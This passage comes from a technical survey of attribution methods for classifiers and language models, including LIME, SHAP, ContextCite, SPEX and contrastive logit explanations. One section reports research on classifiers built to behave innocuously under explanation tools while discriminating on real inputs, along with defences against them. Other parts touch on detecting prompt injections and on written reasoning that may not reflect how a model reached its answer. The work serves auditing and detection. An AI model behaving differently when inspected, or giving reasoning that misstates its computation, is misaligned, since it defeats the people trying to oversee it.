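| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As the kernel narrows, LIME's scores approach those from removing one word at a time. A reader still can't identify the model's rule from one explanation, because a score of 0.37 might come from redundancy or from a model in which the word adds 0.37 to the output.

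Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, found something similar in an image network that classified a photograph as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME divided the photograph into 11 patches and gave the two most important ones scores of 0.4 and 0.3. The probability was 77% with only the first patch visible and 81% with both, so most of the second patch's evidence was redundant. The result also depended on how they hid the other patches. They filled each one with its average colour, which can leave the outlines of objects visible. When they used solid black instead, the network classified the first patch alone as "Siberian husky".

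Sokol and Flach propose a small decision tree as the surrogate instead of a weighted sum. A tree can represent both toy models exactly. For the either-word model, it would check for the first word, output 1 if it is present, and otherwise check for the second. For the both-words model, it would check for the second word only if the first was present. However, a tree that closely reproduces a complicated model may have too many branches to read.

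### Classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP learn about a model mostly from altered inputs, so their scores can be wrong about how it treats ordinary ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building classifiers that discriminated on real data but behaved innocuously on inputs that looked artificial. On real data about criminal defendants, loan applicants and crime rates in US communities, the classifiers' predictions depended entirely on race or gender.

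LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first in 91% to 100% of test cases, depending on the dataset. SHAP was harder to deceive, though it still ranked the race or gender feature below first place in 67% to 100% of cases. Classifiers designed to deceive LIME always made the same decisions as the discriminatory rule on the test data, but those designed to deceive SHAP did so only 75% to 91% of the time. Slack and colleagues concluded that such explanations are not enough to establish whether a classifier discriminates.

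Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on the defendant data and got nearly identical results. They also multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, and the combination seemed harder to fool than either method alone. However, they tested it only against classifiers designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need classifiers designed to fool the combination.

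One defence is to make the altered inputs more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare the deception to that of car makers whose vehicles detected emissions tests. They point out that SHAP combines values from different examples even when they don't fit together, so it may produce a large house with a very low price. They replaced the samples in LIME and SHAP with samples from generative models trained on the data, and let the deceptive classifiers use the same models.

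With the better of these programs, LIME identified the sensitive feature much more often in the data about defendants and loans. It improved little in the data about communities, probably because the programs failed to learn that many of the features are percentages that must add up to 100. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's older method, which estimates Shapley values directly from sampled feature values, was already fairly robust. For classifiers not built to deceive, the new samples changed LIME's explanations considerably but hardly changed SHAP's. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models, since realistic samples depend on it.

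Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, instead look for signs of deception. They compare the classifier's prediction for each altered input with its predictions for similar real ones. If these often disagree, the classifier probably treats altered inputs differently. In their tests, discarding the suspicious altered inputs and recomputing the explanation revealed the hidden features.

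With the right threshold for suspicion, their method caught every deceptive classifier and raised no false alarms. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked, but for LIME it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. So many of LIME's samples are unlike real data that even an honest classifier may give odd answers to them, which makes it harder to tell from a deceptive one. The method is therefore safer to use with SHAP than with LIME when an inspector has to set the threshold in advance.

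These experiments all used tabular data and classifiers designed to deceive. But the same weakness can affect an ordinary text classifier, which may behave differently when half the words are missing. LIME would then use that behaviour to explain the original prediction.

### Replacing the missing words with fluent ones

For text, a large language model can supply more natural samples. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) chooses which words to keep, as LIME does, but uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps. Half of the new texts are meant to preserve the classifier's answer, and half to change it. Words outside the gaps must stay unchanged, because a free paraphrase would change several things at once and the surrogate could not separate their effects. The method uses 20 samples for each text, while LIME usually uses thousands.

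Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked as important, in 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5. On film reviews, LIME-LLM reached 0.681, 34% better than LIME. On ungrammatical sentences, it reached 0.598, only moderately better than random, but this was a 135% improvement over LIME. The percentage is so large because LIME did far worse than random, with an implied score of about 0.25.

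Agreement with annotators also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Mihaila and colleagues restricted the test to correct predictions to focus it on the classifiers' valid reasoning, but a classifier can be right because of words no annotator would mark, such as "Posting" in a newsgroup header. The language model is also given the label each new text should have, and the method tends to remove words that already seem important. If the model replaces "terrible" with "great" because it was instructed to make a review positive, the resulting score partly reflects what the language model associates with positive reviews.

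## What is being explained when a model writes text

LIME and Shapley values require a single number to explain and a fixed list of features. For a sentiment classifier, the number is the probability of a label and the features are the words of the review. When a language model writes a response, it outputs each token and then takes it as input, so someone has to choose which number to explain and which features to use.

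### Five choices

Nguyen lists five choices that together determine what a set of attribution scores means.

| Choice | Some options |
|---|---|
| Score | The logit, probability or log probability of a token |
| What is held fixed | Nothing, or the words the model has already written |
| Output | One token, a sentence or the whole response |
| Generation process | Left to right, or filling in masked tokens over several rounds |
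| Eligible features | The prompt alone, or also the model's own earlier words |

What there is to explain depends on how the model generates text, because a diffusion language model has no next token. If it completes "The capital of France is" over several rounds, one can ask in which round "Paris" was fixed, which makes no sense for a left-to-right model.

Nguyen tested several of these choices with integrated gradients, a method that moves all the token embeddings from zero to their real values in small steps. A token's attribution is its gradient, added up over the steps and multiplied by the distance its embedding moved. Changing only the quantity being explained reordered the prompt tokens considerably. The correlation between rankings, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.57 for the logit and the log probability and 0.47 for the probability and the log probability.

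The second result arises because integrated gradients adds up changes along a path, and the logarithm gives much more weight to the part of the path where the probability is low. If we removed one token at a time instead, the two rankings would be identical, because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together.

An explanation can also hold fixed decisions made inside the model. Nguyen used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. This selection can change abruptly as the embeddings move, and gradients don't capture the jump. The scores should add up to the total change in the output, but with 200 steps the median gap was 47%. Keeping the original selection throughout reduced it to 17%.

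### One translation, three settings

In Nguyen's main example, the prompt is *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and the model writes "Le chien est noir." We can explain this in at least three ways:

- **Next token.** What helped the model predict "noir"? The prompt and "Le chien est" are both eligible.
- **Prompt only.** Which words of the prompt account for "noir", given that the model had already written "Le chien est"? The French words stay in the input but can't receive a score.
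- **Whole span.** Which words of the prompt account for the entire translation? The score is the log probability of the response, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

Some made-up probabilities show how much this matters. Each is for a French word given the prompt and the French words before it.

| Removed from the prompt | Le | chien | est | noir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
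| "dog" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| "black" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

In the prompt-only setting, "black" scores ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.2 and "dog" scores 0.01, since the translation already contains "chien". For the whole span, "dog" scores 4.4 and "black" 3.3. In the next-token setting, we can also remove "Le chien est". The model would then predict that the translation begins with "Le", so the probability of "noir" might fall to 0.0001. That gives the French words a score of 9.2, far above "black", although they contain no information about the dog's colour.

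### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen measured the size of this effect. OLMoE answered 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each, and Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain each token in the next-token setting. The table shows how the attribution was divided, ignoring the sign of the scores.

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Markers that format the conversation | 36% |
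| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| General instructions (the system prompt) | 10% |

Much of the 36% went to the marker at the start of the input, which tends to receive high attribution in language models even though it has no content.

The model's own words were a response to the question, so some of their 29% may reflect the question's influence at an earlier step. Concluding that the question mattered less than those words would therefore be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model's summary of a document includes an invented fact, and most of the attribution goes to the preceding words of the summary. A developer might decide that the document had nothing to do with the error and adjust how the model generates text, when the cause was a misleading sentence in the document.

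The exact shares come from short answers, one model and one attribution method, so they will differ in other settings, but the problem does not depend on them. Deleting the model's own tokens from the results and keeping the other scores does not correct it, because with integrated gradients the score of a prompt token depends on what else changes along the path. When Nguyen held the model's earlier tokens fixed and recalculated the scores, only 56% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same on average.

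Holding earlier words fixed can also hide influence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads a document about a person's birth and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we explain only the second sentence, the document may get almost no credit, because the model can work out the age from the first. Scoring both sentences together would show the document's influence.

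### Removing sentences from a long document

ContextCite adapts LIME to written responses. The features are usually the sentences of a document in the prompt, and the output can be the whole response or any statement in it. The method has four steps:

1. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would write the original statement after reading what is left.
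3. Convert it to log odds and repeat from the first step.
4. Use the lasso to fit a weighted sum that predicts the log odds from the sentences present. The weights are the scores.

Log odds suit a weighted sum better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every altered input equal weight, so its scores measure a sentence's effect when about half the document is missing.

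ContextCite often works with 32 runs, whereas removing one sentence at a time from the Wikipedia articles in one of the tests would take 166 on average. It can use so few because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In a 98-sentence document about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the response. Removing both had about the same effect as adding the effects of removing each separately, as a weighted sum requires.

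Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. They removed the sentences that each method scored highest and measured how far the log probability of each statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, text similarity, attention weights and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights, which show how strongly the model's layers draw on each token, did almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi.

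Redundancy is still a problem. If five sentences state the same fact, the response may change only when all five are missing, which happens in one random deletion out of 32. If the output is 0 in that case and 1 in every other, the best-fitting weight for each sentence is 1/16, so all five look nearly irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. They suggest holding out some of the altered inputs to check whether the weighted sum predicts their outputs.

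Sentences that repeat information the model learned in training can score close to zero too. The scores identify what led the model to write something, rather than what would justify it. This makes them useful for finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, though some test sets were small. One had 20 handwritten examples, and another had the 22 attacks that succeeded out of 1,000 attempts.

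One of ContextCite's misses was arguably correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained an attack. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss this even without the attack.

### When the model returns only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a particular response, which commercial providers often hide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes MExGen, a framework that can work with text alone. The model writes a new response to each altered input, and MExGen measures how similar it is to the original response, for example by comparing embeddings or by using a second model to test whether one text implies the other.

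Text similarity is a cruder measure than probability. If removing a word lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.96 to 0.60, a model that always picks the most probable token will still write "noir", so the similarity score doesn't reflect the drop. In the tests, rankings based on similarity clearly differed from those based on log probability. The closest substitute for log probability was BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the two texts token by token.

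To limit computation on long inputs, MExGen scores whole sentences first, then phrases or words within the most important ones. It computes the scores with C-LIME and L-SHAP, which are modified versions of LIME and Shapley values. C-LIME removes only a few units at a time and might use ten altered inputs per unit, so 40 sentences would need 400 runs. L-SHAP considers only combinations of neighbouring units.

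Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable. PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP software, gives clusters of tokens a shared score.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
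| BBC summaries, DistilBART (306 million parameters) | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| BBC summaries, Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large (770 million) | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP every time, but the margin was small except with DistilBART. Removing one unit at a time did almost as well as the best method for the two smaller models, but clearly worse for Flan-UL2. Flan-UL2 was the only model explained through text similarity, so the reason may be that removing a single unit often left its summary almost unchanged.

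In a survey, 88 people who work with language models compared highlighted explanations of summaries and judged the BERTScore version more faithful than the log-probability version. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that in some cases explanations may lose nothing when only the model's text is available. But the participants could not see what the model relied on, as the researchers acknowledge, so their answers are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the method to three newer open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

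### Explaining generated code

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to programming with a method called FeatureSHAP. When the model is asked to write code, the features are the individual requirements in the request, which another language model separates. When it is asked to describe code, the features are blocks of the program. FeatureSHAP removes features, runs the model again and measures how similar the new output is to the original.

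Grouping tokens saves a lot of computation. For code generation, FeatureSHAP tested about seven combinations of features per request, compared with 142 for TokenSHAP, which scores single tokens. With GPT-4.1-nano, an explanation took about 15 seconds instead of 51 and cost about $0.002 instead of $0.015. However, an exact Shapley calculation for seven features needs 128 combinations, so FeatureSHAP's scores are probably closer to those from removing one requirement at a time and may miss redundant requirements.

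The evidence for accuracy is weaker. Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each request and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences very low scores, with a mean of 0.011 for one model, compared with 0.044 for TokenSHAP and 0.168 for random scores. But removing the inserted sentence restores the original request, which is already known to produce the same output, so a method that removes the sentence as a unit will find almost no effect, however it scores the real requirements.

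GPT-5-mini also did about as well in some of the tests when it just read the request and guessed the scores. It can spot a sentence that doesn't belong without any information about how the other model behaves.

In a survey of 37 students, researchers and software professionals, the typical rating for both faithfulness and usefulness was 4 out of 5. For faithfulness, participants judged whether the highlighted parts were the most important, so this rating also measured plausibility. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but not the others. Vitale and colleagues point out that a requirement may score low either because the model ignored it or because the model would have met it anyway. The cost savings are convincing, but the study doesn't establish that the scores are faithful.

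### Finding features that matter together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although each word is normally negative and only the combination is positive.

SPEX adds a term for each group of features that matters:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

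Here S is the set of features present, T runs over all possible groups, and F(T) is the group's coefficient. It counts with a plus sign if an even number of the group's features are present and a minus sign if the number is odd. For the two toy models, the coefficients are:

| Group | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| No words | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| First word | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Second word | −1/4 | −1/4 |
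| Both words | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The single-word coefficients are the same in both models, which is why LIME with equal weights gave every word a score of 1/2. The models differ in the last row, where the coefficient is negative for redundancy and positive for synergy.

Finding the groups that matter is difficult because a text with 100 features has more than 75 million groups of five alone. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions, to choose which features to mask, so that each large coefficient leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. This takes about 20,000 runs for 100 features, and only about 1.5 times as many for 1,000.

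In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold after noticing that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains small trees to predict the model's output on masked inputs and extracts the coefficients from them. In the tests, ProxySPEX needed between 1,792 and 7,168 runs for a text with 128 sentences, still far more than ContextCite's 32.

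In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and a small sentiment classifier, SPEX predicted the effects of random masking up to about 20% better than methods that give each feature one score. ProxySPEX improved on a weighted sum by about 15% to 25% in tests that included two Llama models with eight billion parameters. These comparisons used inputs with about half their features masked, so they are weaker evidence of how the models handle ordinary text. ProxySPEX also works less well when a group of features matters but its subgroups don't, and both teams admit that long lists of interactions are hard to read.

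For one question about a 128-sentence text, the group of three sentences that SPEX ranked highest matched the three that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators had only listed sentences, without marking any combinations. The match therefore can't confirm that the model combined the sentences in the way SPEX describes.

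Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. In the SHAP scores, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX identified a harmful interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be repeating what it learned from the original puzzle. The interaction fits this explanation, but rewriting the problem without those words could test it more directly.

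### Resampling written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The sentences of this reasoning can also be features, but deleting one may make the rest hard to follow. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead have the model write a different sentence and continue from there. They compare the final answers from many continuations that keep the original sentence with those from continuations in which the replacement has a different meaning.

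If 90 of 100 continuations reach a certain answer with the original sentence and only 40 of 100 do with a replacement, the sentence made that answer much more likely. Because the model rewrites the later text too, the comparison includes indirect effects like the one in the birth-year example. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than those that carried out a calculation. The calculations may still have been necessary, because replacing one has little effect if the model would do the same calculation a few sentences later.

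Resampling can only measure the influence of reasoning that the model writes down. If the model's internal computation has already determined the answer, replacing any of the written sentences may make no difference, and the result won't show how the model reached the answer.

Checking that the written steps lead to the answer doesn't solve this problem. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, gave a second model only the steps, without the original problem, and had it carry them out with tools such as a calculator. When the first model had been right, the second reached the correct answer 98.1% of the time for school arithmetic, but only 38.5% of the time for questions that required facts from several documents. A high rate shows that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer, but the first model may still have reached it another way and written the steps as a justification.

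## Why this word rather than that one: targets, foils and logit differences

Contrastive explanations show why a model gave one output, the target, instead of another, the foil. The explanation depends on the foil. Suppose a model completes "Le chien est" with "noir". The word "black" in the prompt explains why it gave "noir" rather than "blanc" (white), while the masculine gender of "chien" explains why it gave "noir" rather than "noire", the feminine form.

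### Causes that make a difference

The idea comes from philosophy. *Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and most of them make poor explanations. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant there might blame on the drought and a World Health Organization official might blame on the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

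Lipton's rule is to look for a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford did not invite him, but not if both universities did. The rule resembles Mill's method of difference, which is also the basis of the removal methods. Lipton admits that the rule is incomplete. For instance, it doesn't cover cases where there are several differences and some of them favour the foil.

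*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) applied this work to explanations of machines. Miller concludes from research in philosophy and psychology that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

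A contrastive answer can also be much shorter than a complete one. In Miller's example, a program identifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" need only mention that the animal has six legs instead of eight. Flies also have six legs, so an explanation of "beetle" rather than "fly" would mention the number of eyes instead. Miller criticises systems that answer such questions with two complete explanations and leave the reader to find the difference.

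Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that not all why-questions have a hidden alternative, since people sometimes just want to know how something came about.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that researchers often conflate contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive question is about the input as it stands. If a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", we can ask what in the prompt favoured "barking" over "crying", and the answer might be "dog". A counterfactual explanation would be a changed prompt that leads to "crying", such as "Can you stop the baby from". The distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outputs, because any change that removes one produces the other.

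### Subtracting one logit from another

By the softmax formula, log pₜ = uₜ − log Z, where pₜ is the probability of token t, uₜ is its logit, and Z, the normaliser, is the sum of exp(uⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. Since Z is the same for every token, it cancels when we subtract the log probability of the foil f:

log pₜ − log p_f = (uₜ − log Z) − (u_f − log Z) = uₜ − u_f

So if removing a word lowers the logit difference by 1, the ratio of the two probabilities falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, whatever happens to the other tokens.

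Many attribution methods are linear in the output, which means that the score for a difference between two outputs is the difference between their scores. If A(u) is a feature's score for output u, then

A(uₜ − u_f) = A(uₜ) − A(u_f)

If we explain predictions by removing a word, or with plain gradients, integrated gradients or Shapley values, we can get a contrastive explanation by subtracting the foil's complete explanation from the target's. This also works for LIME if the random samples and the selected words stay the same.

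An ordinary explanation of a log probability already contains contrasts. The gradient of log Z is the average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so

∇ log pₜ = ∇uₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇uⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ (∇uₜ − ∇uⱼ)

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. Each bracket is the contrast between the target and one token, and more probable tokens get more weight. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the equivalent result for a classifier: a feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the weighted average of its effects on all the logits.

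For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the gradients of their logits with respect to some feature are 2, 2 and 0. The gradient of the first token's log probability is only 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 2 for its logit. Increasing the feature raises the second token's logit just as much as the first's, so the first token gains probability only from the third.

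Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call a closely related quantity the weighted contrast. It leaves out the target's contrast with itself, which is zero, and rescales the other weights so that they add up to 1:

∇uₜ − Σ_{s≠t} αₛ ∇uₛ, where αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

This weighted contrast is the gradient of the log odds, and multiplying it by 1 − pₜ gives the gradient of the log probability. An explanation of log odds, such as the weight of evidence, therefore compares the target with all the alternatives at once. With only two classes, the log odds equal the logit difference, so the film-review classifier's scores were already contrastive.

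This accounts for a result that Zintgraf and colleagues obtained by removing patches from a photograph of an elephant. The network's three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps of the patches' effects on the three logits looked similar, because much the same features identify every kind. The maps differed when the effects were measured after the softmax, and the ears were the crucial difference. The averaging formula does not apply exactly, because these maps came from removal rather than gradients, but evidence that raises all three logits equally cancels in the same way.

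Wang and Wang show how an explanation can fail without a contrast. For a photograph of a black-footed albatross, a network assigned a probability of 0.22 to the correct species and 0.73 to another seabird, the northern fulmar. They blurred the regions that GradCAM, a gradient method that produces coarse heat maps, had marked as evidence against "albatross". This should have raised the probability of "albatross", but it fell to 0.01. When they instead blurred the regions that a weighted contrast had marked, the probability rose to 0.84.

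Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, confirmed the pattern on many bird photographs in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second species had 0.29 of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that favoured the second species raised this share to 0.46 when the regions came from ordinary GradCAM and to 0.76 when they came from the contrastive version. They could not reproduce the look of the original heat maps, partly because Wang and Wang had not described how they drew them.

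### Three methods for language models

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing methods to language models. They argue that contrasts are especially useful for these models because choosing a word involves many decisions at once, such as its part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and an ordinary explanation mixes the evidence for all of them.

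Let q(y) be the model's output for token y, such as its logit, and xᵢ the embedding of input token i. The gradient of the contrast with respect to that embedding is

g*ᵢ = ∇_{xᵢ} [q(t) − q(f)]

The three contrastive scores for token i are:

- **Gradient norm:** ‖g*ᵢ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g*ᵢ.
- **Gradient × input:** g*ᵢ · xᵢ, which estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero as if the model were linear.
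- **Erasure:** [q(t) − q(t without i)] − [q(f) − q(f without i)], which measures that effect directly.

The last two are simple subtractions, but the gradient norm is not, because taking absolute values is not linear. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the gradient is (3, 0) for the target and (0, 3) for the foil. Each has a norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0. But the gradient of the difference is (3, −3), which has a norm of 6, because changing this embedding could easily shift the choice towards either word. The contrastive norm is zero only if the two gradients are identical. Swapping the target and foil doesn't change it, so it can't show which of them a word makes more likely.

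The gradient methods need a new backward pass for each pair of target and foil. Erasure takes more computation for one pair, but each run returns logits for the whole vocabulary, so one set of erasures gives the scores against every single-token foil.

### "Can you stop the dog from"

Yin and Neubig's main example is this prompt, which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word does matter, since it rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit after it too. Some invented logits show how the contrasts work:

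| Removed from the prompt | barking | crying | walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| "from" | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| "dog" | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| "stop" | 11 | 8 | 12 |

Removing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 3 and leaves that of "crying" unchanged, so its contrastive score against "crying" is 3 − 0 = 3. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Word | "barking" alone | "barking" rather than "crying" | "barking" rather than "walking" |
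|---|---|---|---|
| from | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| stop | 1 | 0 | 3 |

"From" has the highest attribution score when "barking" is explained alone, "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking". With the full prompt, "barking" is about 20 (e³) times as probable as "crying", but without "dog" the two are equally probable.

Removing "stop" lowers "barking" by 1 and raises "walking" by 2, which together give "stop" its score of 3. Most of that score comes from evidence against the foil, "walking". People also give explanations of this kind. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Elmo drank water rather than tea because he hates tea, an explanation that includes no reason in favour of water. A contrastive score adds evidence for the target to evidence against the foil, so a reader needs the separate scores to tell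 them apart.

A word that scores zero may still have affected the logits. "From" scores zero against both foils because it raises the logits of all three words by 5, just as being hot was a reason both to open the door and to turn on the air conditioning. Wang and Wang point out that raising every class's logit by the same amount changes no prediction, so it should earn no credit. But "from" presumably raises "-ing" words and not the rest of the vocabulary, which may be why "barking" is a likely prediction at all. A contrast between two "-ing" words can't show whether "from" raised only "-ing" words or the whole vocabulary equally.

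Shared evidence cancels only with logits or log probabilities, not with plain probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has one more token, a question mark, with a logit of 2 after the full prompt and 9 without "from", since "Can you stop the dog?" is a complete question. Removing "from" then has this effect:

| | Full prompt | Without "from" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "barking" | 0.84 | 0.12 |
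| Probability of "crying" | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Difference | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |

Measured in probabilities, "from" has a score of 0.69 for "barking" rather than "crying", although "barking" is about 20 times as probable as "crying" whether or not "from" is in the input.

### The direction that separates two answers

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, look for the contrast inside the model instead of at its output. A class's logit is the product w · h, where h is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer and w is the class's own list of weights. The logit difference is therefore also a single product:

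uₜ − u_f = d · h, where d = wₜ − w_f

Only the part of h that lies along the direction d affects the choice between the two classes. Jacovi and colleagues keep this part and discard the rest, an operation called projection:

C(h) = [(d · h) / (d · d)] d

They illustrate the aim with a biography of a dentist that mentions a medical centre and oral surgery. A good explanation of "dentist rather than accountant" should differ from one of "dentist rather than surgeon". To see how the projection separates the two explanations, suppose h has just two numbers, the first for signs of medical work and the second for signs of work on teeth, and that h = (5, 2).

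| Class | Weights | Logit | d | Projection of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | (3, 2) | 19 | | |
| Surgeon | (3, 0) | 15 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Accountant | (−1, 0) | −5 | (4, 2) | (4.8, 2.4) |

With "surgeon" as the foil, the projection removes the medical evidence and keeps only the evidence about teeth, while with "accountant" it keeps nearly everything. In the "surgeon" case, the logits of "dentist" and "surgeon" fall to 4 and 0, but their difference is still 4. According to a footnote in the paper, the two logits stay the same, but only their difference does.

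Jacovi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that assigns biographies to 27 professions. For biographies it labelled "attorney", they replaced h with its projection and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, where zero means no change. The change was 0.5 when the foil was "DJ" and 2.2 when it was "paralegal". The features that separate an attorney from a DJ include most of what makes the model predict "attorney", unlike those that separate an attorney from a paralegal.

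The method scores each word by masking it and measuring the change in pₜ/(pₜ + p_f), the target's share of the two classes' combined probability. This share depends only on the logit difference, which the projection preserves. For a fixed target and foil, the method therefore ranks words exactly as contrastive erasure would with the same mask token. The projection shows which part of h the last layer uses to separate the two classes, but not how the earlier layers produced it.

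### Choosing a foil

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that an explanation with no stated foil may still implicitly contrast the prediction with a particular alternative. They looked at mistakes in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible labels. In most of their examples, the ordinary explanation highlighted the same words as one of the two contrastive explanations.

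When the model makes a mistake, the natural foil is the correct answer. In other cases, Miller suggests asking users, because the alternative they name points to the part of the model they don't understand. But users don't always have an alternative in mind, and a developer who explains thousands of predictions can't ask about each one.

The formulas accept any foil, however implausible. With the question mark as the foil, "from" scores (12 − 2) − (7 − 9) = 12, far more than any score in the earlier table. The score is correct, but it only reflects that the sentence was unfinished. Miller quotes Lipton's advice that the target and foil should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. A rough equivalent for language models is to choose a foil that is probable under the model. "Walking" had a probability of 0.11 after the full prompt, while the question mark had 0.00004.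 The rule has exceptions, since the user may want to ask about a correct answer to which the model gave a very low probability.

The improbable question mark also shows how gradients and removal differ. Its weight in the gradient of the log probability of "barking" is only 0.00004, so it barely affects the gradient. But removing "from" lowers that log probability by 2.0, entirely because the question mark becomes the most probable token.

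When there are several good foils, we can average the contrasts, use only the strongest foil, or weight the foils by their probabilities as Wang and Wang do. We can also treat the foils as one alternative and use the log odds of the target against all of them together. For "barking" against "crying" and "walking", these give different answers:

| Treatment of the two foils | dog | stop |
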